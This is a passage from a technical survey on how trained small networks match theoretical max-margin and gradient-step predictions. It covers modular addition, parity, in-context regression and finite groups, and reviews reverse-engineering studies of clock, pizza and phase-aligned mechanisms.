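Both derivations predict the trained weights in enough detail that a small training run could contradict the predictions. The theorists therefore trained networks in the settings they had analysed, or in similar ones.

### Addition modulo 71

Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 71, using gradient descent with an L2,3 penalty of 0.0001. The network was wide enough for Theorem 7, which requires 280 neurons for this modulus. They trained it for 40,000 steps. Because late in training the gradient shrinks exponentially, they doubled the learning rate ten times during the first 10,000 steps, from 0.05 to 51.2.

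To measure how close each neuron came to a single wave, they computed the share of its input list's Fourier power at the strongest frequency. The power of a frequency is the squared size of its coefficient. They counted each frequency together with its mirror image, which gives a pure wave a share of 1, a one-hot list about 0.03, and a list of random numbers about 0.12 on average.

After training, the share was almost exactly 1 for every neuron. The neurons were spread nearly evenly over the 35 frequencies, and the normalised margin approached the predicted maximum.

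The margin is the most demanding of these measures. The power share describes only the input weights, so a neuron could score 1 with the wrong output frequency or misaligned phases. Either fault would lower the margin. A phase error of 26 degrees, for example, reduces a neuron's contribution by 10%. The even spread of neurons across frequencies is weaker evidence. Random starting weights favour no frequency, so if each neuron settled on one by chance, the counts would still be roughly equal. The optimum requires each frequency to have an equal share of the total cubed length, which a count of neurons doesn't measure.

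One apparent gap between the run and the theory is the penalty. Wei and colleagues' theorem concerns a penalty that shrinks to zero, whereas this one stayed fixed. For modular addition the difference turns out not to matter. If the training data are all 5,041 sums, the averaging steps in the derivation also give a bound on the cross-entropy loss of any network with L2,3 norm $R$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta) \;\ge\; \log\!\big(1+(p-1)\,e^{-\gamma^* R^3}\big).$$

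The loss on one sum is $\log\big(1+\sum_{c} e^{f[c]-f[a+b]}\big)$, where $c$ runs over the wrong answers. The exponential is convex, so replacing the wrong scores with their average cannot raise the loss. The resulting expression is a convex function of the class-weighted margin $g'$, so replacing $g'$ with its average over all sums cannot raise it either, and that average is at most $\gamma^*R^3$. The loss reaches the resulting lower bound only if all the wrong answers score the same, all the gaps are equal and every neuron is a best neuron, which makes it a max-margin network. So at any given norm, the max-margin networks have the lowest loss, and the penalty determines only how large the weights become (unless it is strong enough to push them all to zero). The run therefore tests only whether gradient descent finds the global minimiser.

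### ReLU neurons and parity

In a second run on the same task, Morwani and colleagues replaced the square activations with ReLUs and the L2,3 penalty with an ordinary L2 penalty. The power shares clustered around 0.9, so each neuron was nearly, but not exactly, a single wave. The neurons again covered the frequencies almost evenly.

No theorem describes the optimum for this ReLU network, so its margin can't be compared with a predicted one. The missing tenth could be a feature of the optimum, or training may not have reached the optimum. The run does show that weights can become nearly wave-shaped without squaring neurons or the L2,3 norm.

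They also tested the parity theorem on ten-bit inputs, where four of the bits determined the label. The network had 40 neurons, five times the required number, and trained for 30,000 steps with an L2,5 penalty of 0.001. The neurons with the largest weights had the predicted form, with equal weights on the four relevant bits and none on the rest, and the margin approached its predicted maximum of about 0.61. The paper's appendix calls these neurons quadratic, but this must be an error for quartic, the term used in the results figure. Squaring neurons produce products of at most two bits, so they can't compute the parity of four.

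Morwani and colleagues don't report how many random seeds they used in any of these runs. They obtained similar agreement in a run on the symmetric group S5.

### Sums of three, four and five numbers

Li and colleagues tested their extension of the theorem on sums of four numbers modulo 47. They used 2,944 neurons, exactly the width the theorem requires (128 for each of the 23 frequencies). After training, nearly all of each neuron's power was on one frequency, and the neurons covered all the frequencies almost evenly. They found the same pattern for sums of three numbers modulo 97, with 1,536 neurons, and sums of five numbers modulo 23, with 5,632 neurons. They ran every experiment with three seeds.

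These runs meet the theorem's assumptions less closely than the addition run modulo 71. The network trained on only half of the 4.9 million possible inputs, but the proof needs all of them. A max-margin network for the full dataset has the same margin on any half of it, but some other network might have a larger margin on that half. The optimiser is also uncertain, because the main text describes stochastic gradient descent and the appendix lists settings for AdamW. Li and colleagues didn't track the margin, so their runs confirm the shape of the neurons but don't show how close the networks came to the optimum.

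They also trained a one-layer transformer with 160 attention heads on sums of four numbers modulo 31. The matrices that determine its attention scores took the form of two-dimensional cosine waves. The margin theorem doesn't apply to softmax attention, so this result doesn't test the theorem.

### One linear attention layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer to test whether it would learn the weights they had constructed. Each prompt held ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. They drew the input entries uniformly between −1 and 1 and the hidden coefficients from a standard Gaussian, and added no noise. They used the Adam optimiser with no penalty on the weights. Every step used 2,048 new prompts, so the layer couldn't memorise a fixed set.

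They compared the trained layer with the constructed layer, which takes one gradient step from zero coefficients. The constructed layer has one free parameter, the learning rate, which they chose by testing values on 10,000 prompts. They ran the comparison on another 10,000 prompts and repeated the training with five seeds.

For a given prompt, each layer predicts $\beta^\top x$ with its own vector $\beta$. The comparison measured the distance between the predictions, the distance between the two $\beta$ vectors, and the vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The two layers had the same loss, and their $\beta$ vectors were almost perfectly aligned.

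These measures show a match in behaviour, because they compare what the layers compute. To compare the weights, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained layer with the constructed one and measured the loss of the result. Two layers that compute the same function can still differ in scale or sign, which would make their average useless, so the team first divided the trained key–query product by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the value–projection product by the same number. After this correction, the weights matched too. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two originals, and plots of the corrected products looked the same as the construction.

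Prompts outside the training range provided a further test. With ten examples in ten dimensions, the best gradient step leaves about 49% of the variance unexplained. If the inputs are twice as large as in training, the same formula gives an error about five times the variance of the answers, much worse than always answering 0, while least squares would still be exact. The trained layer's error rose steeply with the input range, exactly as gradient descent's did. The two also had the same losses when the hidden coefficients were rescaled, but that test is less informative, because the error of any method linear in the $y_i$ grows in proportion to the variance of the answers.

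They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single application. Both the layer and the gradient step quickly diverged. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps, and by the same amount.

### Uniform inputs and the Gaussian theorem

Mahankali and colleagues' later proof assumes Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't directly cover this experiment. The proof relies on rotational symmetry, which inputs drawn uniformly from a cube don't have.

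A weaker symmetry is enough, however. The cube looks the same after reversing the sign of one coordinate or swapping two of them. The proof has to show that the matrices $\mathbb E[gg^\top]$ and $\mathbb E[\hat w g^\top]$ are multiples of the identity. The sign reversals force their off-diagonal entries to be zero, and the swaps make their diagonal entries equal. The rest of the argument then goes through unchanged, so a gradient step is also optimal for uniform inputs. Only the learning rate is different. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions it is

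$$\eta = \frac{3}{n+d-\frac15},$$

or about 0.15 in this experiment. Gaussian inputs with the same variance would give $3/(n+d+1)$, or about 0.14.

### Where the attention layer fell short

In a set of ten runs with different seeds, the layer sometimes made almost no progress for a very long time before the loss suddenly fell to the level of gradient descent. This was probably because the starting weights were tiny, which put the layer close to the all-zero layer, where the gradient vanishes. With two attention heads instead of one, training was fast for every seed.

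The match also depended on the amount of training data. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer on a fixed set of prompts instead of new ones. It failed to align with gradient descent when the set was very small, but they report almost perfect alignment with more than 2,048 prompts.

Restoring the softmax made the match worse. A single softmax head couldn't reach the loss of one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, apparently by cancelling an unwanted term that the softmax adds to the output. For a small score $s$, the softmax weight is roughly proportional to $1+s$, and the constant 1 produces the unwanted term. If one head uses the score $s$ and the other uses $-s$, subtracting their outputs removes the constant and leaves $2s$. The trained heads had approximately this structure, although they still fell slightly short of gradient descent. Layer normalisation, which standardises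 the entries of each token, also raised the loss, and extra heads didn't help much.

### A recurrent network that takes the same step

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and stores information in a hidden state. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* that a simple recurrent network with gates can reproduce linear attention exactly. Its input gates multiply two linear functions of the current token. Some hidden neurons keep a running total of these products, which can serve as the sum over examples. Others hold only the current token, which is the query at the end of the input. An output gate then multiplies the totals by the query.

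They trained such a network on prompts with twelve examples, each with three inputs and three outputs. Its final loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best single gradient step. They also expanded the function the network applies to a single token into a polynomial. For a gradient step, the first output should be $\eta\,(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2)\,y_1$ with $\eta = 0.0676$. The trained network's coefficients for these three terms, averaged over four seeds, were between 0.0681 and 0.0682, and all the other terms were negligible.

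The network stored the computation more compactly than a direct copy of attention would. The general construction, which copies attention directly, needs 42 hidden neurons for tokens with six entries. A gradient step needs only the nine products of an output with an input and the three entries of the query, so 12 neurons can hold them. When Zucchet and colleagues varied the network's size, its loss fell to that of a gradient step at around the size this compact construction requires.

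Mahankali and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this network, which can compute functions that a linear attention layer can't. LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs with more nonlinear operations, can too, and they did better than one gradient step when they had enough parameters. When Zucchet and colleagues tested them on coefficients with twice the training variance, the GRU did best, even though the researchers had proved that GRU layers can't implement linear attention.

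### Softmax attention and logistic regression

For classification, the softmax can help instead of getting in the way. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider prompts in which each label $y_i$ is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of $x_i^\top\theta^*$ for a hidden vector $\theta^*$. The layer has to output an estimate of the direction of $\theta^*$. With $z_i = y_ix_i$, the exponential loss of an estimate $\theta$ is the average of $e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$ over the examples. If the attention scores are $-\theta^\top z_i$, softmax attention computes

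$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}\,z_i}{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}},$$

which is the negative gradient divided by the loss. Adding a multiple of this to $\theta$ is a step of normalised gradient descent.

Zhang and Cao prove that training reaches a layer of this kind. The training problem has a unique minimiser, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor at every training step. They train the layer to imitate the result of one ordinary gradient step, but the trained layer implements the normalised step instead. This is probably because softmax weights always sum to 1, so the layer can't copy the way ordinary gradient steps shrink as the loss falls.

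Stacking layers with the constructed weights produces one normalised step per layer. If the examples are separable, the estimate converges in direction to their max-margin classifier as the number of layers grows. The network maximises this margin while processing a prompt, with its weights fixed. The proof leaves open whether a layer trained only on labels would find the same algorithm, because the teacher already supplies a gradient step.

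### Inside and outside the theorems' settings

In the settings the theorems cover, training brought both the squaring network and the linear attention layer close to the optimum. A match in weights is also strong evidence about mechanism here, because each network has only one hidden layer or one attention operation, and a short formula describes its entire computation.

But the theorists chose training conditions that favour agreement between the derivations and the trained networks, such as an L2,3 penalty, a rising learning rate and an unlimited supply of new prompts. Few practitioners train networks this way. The results also changed with the architecture. ReLU neurons only approximated single waves, one softmax head did worse than a gradient step, and a GRU did better. A successful run in the theorem's setting therefore gives little reason to expect the same algorithm in a standard transformer,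 so researchers have to examine the transformer's weights directly.

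## What reverse engineering finds in modular-addition networks

Theorem 7 makes four predictions that can be checked in a trained network: every neuron has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, every frequency appears in some neuron, and all the wrong answers to a sum get the same score. Researchers have mostly reverse-engineered networks trained outside the theorem's setting, with ReLU neurons and the AdamW optimiser. The first two predictions hold up well in these networks. The third holds in some and fails badly in others, and the fourth mostly fails.

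### Single-frequency neurons

Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU neurons. The network represents each input number by an embedding, a trained list of 128 values that is the same in both input positions. They trained the network on 30% of the sums modulo 113 for 40,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1.

A modulus of 113 allows 56 frequencies. The trained embedding had appreciable weight on only six of them, and the later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The output weights of each of these neurons consisted almost entirely of the same frequency.

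Interventions confirmed that the network relies on this structure. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. The output weights use ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four networks trained with other random seeds each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

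*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a larger sample of 151 transformers trained on addition modulo 59, with the attention fixed so that each input always gets the same weight. In 100 of them, every neuron's input weights had the same strongest frequency as its output weights. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions.

Zhong and colleagues found more exceptions. They called a network circular if the four main directions of its embedding were, on average, at least 99.5% pure waves. Only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers met this standard, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. A network that fails the test could still be built from waves, since one direction can mix two frequencies of similar strength. Zhong and colleagues left the networks that failed for future study, so their main results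 cover only the minority that passed.

### The clock and the pizza

Two different algorithms can use the same waves. Let $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some frequency $k$, and place each number $a$ on a circle at $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$. The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$

with a similar formula for the sine. It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by

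$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

Attention can do the multiplication because it multiplies each token's contribution by a weight that also depends on the tokens. Two of the four heads in Nanda and colleagues' transformer worked this way. The weight on the first number was about 0.5 plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

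The average points at half the summed angle, or in exactly the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the right answer in both cases. The network can double it approximately with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons make an absolute value. The resulting score is

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

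The extra factor is a weakness because when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other on the circle, their average is at the centre and carries no information about the sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another.

The factor can also be used to test which algorithm a network uses, because the clock's score for the correct answer is 1 for every pair, while the pizza's depends on $a-b$. Zhong and colleagues take the standard deviation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, was 0.85 for a standard transformer and 0.17 for one with constant attention. A second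 measure compares how the scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings, which should be identical for the pizza because it uses only the embeddings' sum. The similarity of the responses was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

An intervention also suggested that the constant-attention network uses the pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the network's embedding, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed at particular values of $a-b$. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

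Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention pattern they kept. Most circular networks were clocks when attention was strong and pizzas when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. Finding waves in a network's weights is therefore not enough to tell which algorithm it uses.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which examines networks trained with different learning rules on addition modulo 31, shows that a good fit alone can't establish whether a network learned the clock or the pizza. The clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in artificial pizza scores, and the pizza's waves explain 81% of the variation in artificial clock scores. The trained networks had distance irrelevances between 0.976 and 0.990, far from the pizza range. Adding the pizza's terms to the clock's improved the fit for these networks by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19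 for an artificial pizza.

### Phase alignment

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by He, Wang and colleagues, studies a network much closer to the theorem's. It has one-hot inputs and one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and the researchers trained it with AdamW on all 529 sums modulo 23. Its main structural difference from the theorem's network is that both inputs share the same weights. A neuron with input list $\theta$ and output list $\xi$ contributes $\xi(j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta(x)+\theta(y))$ to the score of answer $j$.

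In the theorem's notation, sharing means $u = v$, so the two input phases equal a single phase $\phi$. Phase alignment then means that the output phase is $2\phi$. He and colleagues found that the trained neurons satisfy this relation almost exactly. The neurons at each frequency also had nearly equal amplitudes and phases spread evenly around the circle.

Yip and colleagues found the same doubling in their constant-attention transformers and worked out what it does. For one frequency, a neuron's input is proportional to $\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos\big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\big)$. Leaving out the first factor, which is the same for all neurons of that frequency, the sum over neurons approximates the integral

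$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Cutting off the negative half of a wave creates a component at twice its frequency. The doubled output phase makes that component add up across neurons, while the other components cancel. The sum over neurons approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under the curve.

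In the network studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. An error bound derived from the weights alone, without running the network on all its inputs, was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. This is loose, but below the 100% at which the bound would be uninformative. The rule was less reliable across seeds. Of the 100 networks with fully matching frequencies, 78 showed a close linear relation between input and output phases at every frequency they used.

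He and colleagues describe the cancellation as a majority vote, in which each neuron's score is biased but the biases cancel when the scores are added. They tested how much this depends on the ReLU by replacing it in the trained network without retraining.

| Activation at test time | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (as trained) | 0.000000012 | 100% |
| Absolute value | 0.000 | 100% |
| $x^2$ | 0.000 | 100% |
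| $x^4$ | 0.000031 | 100% |
| $x^8$ | 0.051 | 100% |
| $\log(1+e^{2x})$ | 0.0012 | 100% |
| $e^x$ | 0.00065 | 100% |
| $x$ | 4.246 | 4.1% |
| $x^3$ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

Random guessing would get 4.3%. The doubled phase explains the pattern. Two neurons with phases $\phi$ and $\phi+\pi$ receive inputs of opposite sign, but their output waves are identical because doubling the phases turns the difference of $\pi$ into $2\pi$. Their contributions therefore cancel under an odd function such as $x^3$ and add under an even one. ReLU equals $x/2 + |x|/2$, and only the $|x|/2$ term matters here. The experiment also gives some reason to think that an analysis of squaring neurons applies to ReLU networks, at least those with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs.

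### Ties among wrong answers

Sharing the input weights has a cost. Write $X$, $Y$ and $J$ for $wx$, $wy$ and $wj$, and suppose the neurons square their input. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\big(\cos(X+\phi)+\cos(Y+\phi)\big)^2 ={}& 1+\cos(X-Y)+\cos(X+Y+2\phi)\\ &+\tfrac12\cos(2X+2\phi)+\tfrac12\cos(2Y+2\phi).\end{aligned}$$

Next we multiply by the output wave $\cos(J+2\phi)$ and average over evenly spread phases. The first two terms vanish, but the other three contain the same $2\phi$ as the output wave, so they all survive:

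$$\tfrac12\cos(X+Y-J)+\tfrac14\cos(2X-J)+\tfrac14\cos(2Y-J).$$

Adding up all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies turns each cosine into a spike. The score of answer $j$ is proportional to

$$-\tfrac12+\tfrac p4\,\mathbf 1[j = x+y]+\tfrac p8\,\mathbf 1[j=2x]+\tfrac p8\,\mathbf 1[j=2y],$$

where all the equalities are modulo $p$. This is Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues, up to a constant factor. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer 8 scores 5.25. The answers 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, score 2.375, and every other answer scores −0.5. The network is still right, and larger weights make it as confident as one likes, but the wrong answers don't tie.

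With separate input weights, the term that produced the peak at $2x$ becomes $\frac14\cos(2X-J+\phi_u-\phi_v)$. It cancels if the differences $\phi_u-\phi_v$ are spread evenly across neurons. Sharing the weights fixes every difference at 0, so the term can't cancel. For two different numbers, separate phases would double the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one without changing any amplitude. The prediction therefore fails because of the architecture, and its failure doesn't show that training missed an optimum.

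In ReLU networks, the false peaks come from the same factor that causes the pizza's weakness, $|\cos\frac{w(x-y)}{2}|$. This factor expands into a constant, a smaller wave $\cos w(x-y)$, and still smaller terms. Multiplying that wave by $\cos w(x+y-j)$ gives waves in $2x-j$ and $2y-j$, which produce the false peaks. With all frequencies present, these peaks are about a third as high as the true one, compared with half for squaring neurons.

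Some transformers have a remedy. Yip and colleagues noticed that in about 84% of neurons the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one, with a phase of roughly $2\phi+\pi$. Its contribution to the scores is proportional to

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This has the same form as the leading false-peak term but the opposite sign. It also adds to the correct answer's score where $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle, which is where the pizza algorithm is weakest. A second frequency is therefore useful in a network with a shared embedding, though it would waste norm in Theorem 7's network.

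The correction makes the output hard to classify. Yip and colleagues chose constant-attention networks because they implement the pizza, yet the clock formula fitted the scores better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. When they isolated the part of the scores that comes from the absolute value in the ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85. A network can therefore use the pizza's method and produce scores that look like the clock's. Zhong and colleagues had already seen the doubled frequencies in a pizza network, though removing them after training lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

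The wrong answers also don't tie when frequencies are missing, since they all get the same score only if the network uses every frequency. If Nanda and colleagues' transformer weighted its five frequencies equally, the right answer would score 5. The wrong answers would average about 0, but the one 16 places from the right answer would score 2.6. With the same five frequencies, the theorem's squaring network would reach only about 48% of the maximum margin.

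### How many frequencies are enough

A network can solve the task with far fewer frequencies than the theorem requires. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) draw an analogy between the Chinese remainder theorem and the way frequencies combine. By that theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

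A prime modulus has no factors to use in this way, but a frequency can do something similar. A ReLU neuron is active only on part of its wave, so it picks out a set of answers that lie close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. A neuron with another frequency orders the numbers differently and picks out a different set, and the right answer is in both.

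They also proved how many frequencies suffice. Suppose the score is a sum of $m$ cosines with random frequencies and equal weights, so that the right answer scores $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, every wrong answer scores at least $\delta m$ lower, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a 10% gap. For a modulus of a million, twelve do. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

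On this account, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They compute a wave in $a+b$ differently but combine the waves in the same way. Zhong and colleagues count them as different algorithms because the intermediate steps differ. The two groups largely agree about the computations, so much of the dispute is about how abstractly to define an algorithm. When the question is whether two mechanisms match, the intermediate steps matter, so the clock and the pizza are distinct.

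The bound doesn't explain why a network would use only a few frequencies. Adding more would still raise the margin, and some networks use every frequency.

### Why some networks use every frequency

The table compares four of the studies. The last column gives the number of frequencies used and the number available.

| Study | Network | Inputs | Modulus | Share of sums | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
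| Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, squaring | One-hot, separate weights | 71 | 100% | 35 of 35 |
| He and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | One-hot, shared weights | 23 | 100% | 11 of 11 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Transformer, ReLU | Trained embedding | 113 | 30% | 3 to 5 of 56 |
| Yip and colleagues | Transformer with constant attention, ReLU | Trained embedding | 59 | 80% | Mostly 3 to 5 of 29 |

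Comparing the rows can't identify the cause, because several things change at once. Experiments that vary one factor at a time are more informative.

The number of frequencies did not rise towards 56 when Nanda and colleagues increased the share of sums used for training and kept the modulus, architecture and weight decay fixed. Networks trained on 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the sums used 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 4 frequencies. There was only one network at each share and none at 100%, so the share might still matter, since both studies with every frequency used all the sums.

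Width probably doesn't explain why the networks use different numbers of frequencies. Three of the four studies used 512 neurons. Theorem 7's construction needs 448 for a modulus of 113, and the transformer that used five frequencies had a comparable number. Its 128-dimensional embedding also had room for 64 frequencies, at two dimensions each. The modulus doesn't explain the difference either. Nanda and colleagues found four or five frequencies for a modulus of 109 and three or four for 53, although they had to raise the weight decay to 5 for the smaller modulus.

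The effect of the norm is harder to isolate. Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network kept nearly even coverage under an L2 penalty, but they changed the activation and the norm together, so the run doesn't show how an L2 penalty would affect squaring neurons.

Regularisation does make some difference in transformers. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, six networks used five to nine frequencies, and their embeddings were no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. Some of the networks still had a high test loss, so part of this spread may come from unfinished training.

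The most direct evidence is about architecture. McCracken and colleagues started from a network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which learned all the frequencies. It learned far fewer when they added either a trained embedding or more hidden layers. Attention can't be the main cause of the drop, because these networks had none and the mechanism in Yip and colleagues' transformers didn't depend on it.

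The L2 penalty may explain why an embedding would have this effect. With one-hot inputs, the penalty on the input weights is their sum of squares, so spreading a given total over 56 frequencies instead of 5 doesn't change it. With a trained embedding, the effective input weights are a product of two matrices, and the penalty applies to each factor. A standard result is that the smallest penalty for a given product is twice the sum of the product's singular values, which measure its strength in each independent direction. Each frequency needs two directions, so spreading the same sum of squares evenly over 56 frequencies instead of 5 multiplies this smallest penalty by $\sqrt{56/5}$, or about 3.3.

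An extra hidden layer adds another matrix factor, so it could have a similar effect. This heuristic leaves out the output weights and the gain in margin from more frequencies, so it gives the direction of the effect but can't predict that a network will end up with five frequencies. If it is right, a trained embedding changes which network is optimal, and a network with few frequencies may be close to the best one for its architecture and norm.

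## Finite groups: one theorem and three reverse-engineered accounts

Modular addition is a special case of multiplication in a finite group, and Morwani and colleagues proved a similar theorem for many other groups. Three teams have reverse engineered networks trained on group multiplication, mostly using the same group and architecture. They largely agree about the weights of single neurons but disagree about how the neurons together compute the answer, much as the clock and pizza algorithms use the same waves in different ways.

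### From frequencies to representations

A finite group is a finite set with an associative rule for multiplying its elements. One element, the identity, leaves every other unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to $p-1$ form a group under addition modulo $p$. The six rearrangements of three objects form another, called S3, where $ab$ means doing $b$ first and then $a$. The order matters in S3, since swapping the first two places of XYZ and then the last two gives YZX, while the opposite order gives ZXY.

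A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element so that $\rho(ab) = \rho(a)\rho(b)$. It is irreducible if no smaller nonzero subspace is mapped into itself by all the matrices. S3 has three irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element. The sign representation assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation assigns each rearrangement a 2 × 2 matrix that describes how it rotates or reflects an equilateral triangle with the three objects at its corners.

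Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, point out that the frequencies in modular addition are representations too. Frequency $k$ maps the number $a$ to a rotation by the angle $2\pi ka/p$, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. The entries of the rotation matrices are sine and cosine waves. The three representations of S3 have $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$ entries, each a function on the group's six elements. Every function on the group is a unique linear combination of these six, just as every list of $p$ numbers is a sum of waves.

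The cosine that peaks at the right answer also has a counterpart, the character $\chi(g)$. This is the trace of $\rho(g)$, the sum of its diagonal entries, and it is largest when $\rho(g)$ is the identity matrix. So $\chi(abc^{-1})$ is largest when $c = ab$. For a rotation, $\chi(abc^{-1})$ equals $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. The table shows these scores for S3.

| Candidate answer | Sign | Standard | Sign + 2 × standard |
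|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Three that differ from it by a swap | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two that differ from it by a rotation | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Unlike the sign representation, the standard representation can single out the right answer. Combining the two in proportion to their dimensions makes all the wrong answers tie, as adding up all the frequencies does in modular addition.

### Theorem 9

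The theorem concerns the same squaring network and L2,3 norm as before, with all $|G|^2$ products as data, where $|G|$ is the number of elements. Let $d_n$ and $\chi_n$ be the dimension and character of the $n$th irreducible representation, leaving out the trivial one. If the network has at least $2\sum_n d_n^3$ neurons and

$$\sum_n d_n^{1.5}\,\chi_n(g) < 0 \quad\text{for every } g \text{ except the identity},$$

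then the maximum margin is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{2}{3\sqrt{3|G|}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum_n d_n^{2.5}} .$$

In any network that reaches it, each neuron's input and output weights lie in a single non-trivial representation, meaning they are combinations of that representation's matrix entries. Every non-trivial representation appears in at least one neuron.

The required width comes from expanding the character $\chi(abc^{-1})$ in matrix entries. The expansion is a sum of $d^3$ products of the form $\rho(a)_{ij}\,\rho(b)_{jk}\,\rho(c)_{ik}$, and two squaring neurons can compute each product. Modular addition needs a separate theorem because Theorem 9 assumes that a $d$-dimensional representation has $d^2$ independent entries, but a rotation matrix has only two.

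The condition on characters comes from the class-weighted margin. In modular addition, equal weights on the wrong answers worked because all frequencies were equally good. Here, equal weights would favour the sign representation, which can't solve the task alone. If a wrong answer with $abc^{-1} = g$ gets weight $\tau(g)$, the best neuron of length 1 in representation $n$ has average margin

$$\frac{2}{(3|G|)^{1.5}}\cdot\frac{d_n - \sum_g \tau(g)\,\chi_n(g)}{d_n^{1.5}} .$$

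These values are equal for all representations only if

$$\tau(g) = -\,\frac{\sum_n d_n^{1.5}\chi_n(g)}{\sum_n d_n^{2.5}} .$$

Weights can't be negative, so the sum in the numerator can't be positive. If the sum is negative, every wrong answer has positive weight and must tie with the others. A tie among all the wrong answers requires every representation, by the same spike argument used for frequencies. In S3, each answer that differs by a swap has weight 0.15 and each that differs by a rotation has weight 0.27, and the weights add up to 1 before rounding.

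Morwani and colleagues report that the condition holds for symmetric groups (the groups of all rearrangements of $k$ objects) up to S5. It holds only narrowly for S5, where the sum for five-cycles (rearrangements that move five objects around in one cycle) is −0.30, and it fails for S6, where that sum is +11. When the condition fails, each neuron in a max-margin network still uses only one representation, but some representations may not appear in the network, and only some of the wrong answers tie for the highest wrong score.

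The calculation also gives the form of a best neuron, which the theorem doesn't spell out. Up to scale, its weights are

$$u(a) = s^\top\rho(a)\,r, \qquad v(b) = r^\top\rho(b)\,t, \qquad w(c) = s^\top\rho(c)\,t$$

for some unit vectors $r$, $s$ and $t$. The shared vectors are the counterpart of phase alignment. The vectors themselves can point in any direction.

### The S5 run

S5 has 120 elements and six non-trivial irreducible representations: the sign, the four-dimensional standard representation, its product with the sign (the sign-standard), two of dimension 5, and one of dimension 6. The theorem requires 1,190 neurons and predicts a maximum margin of about 0.00013.

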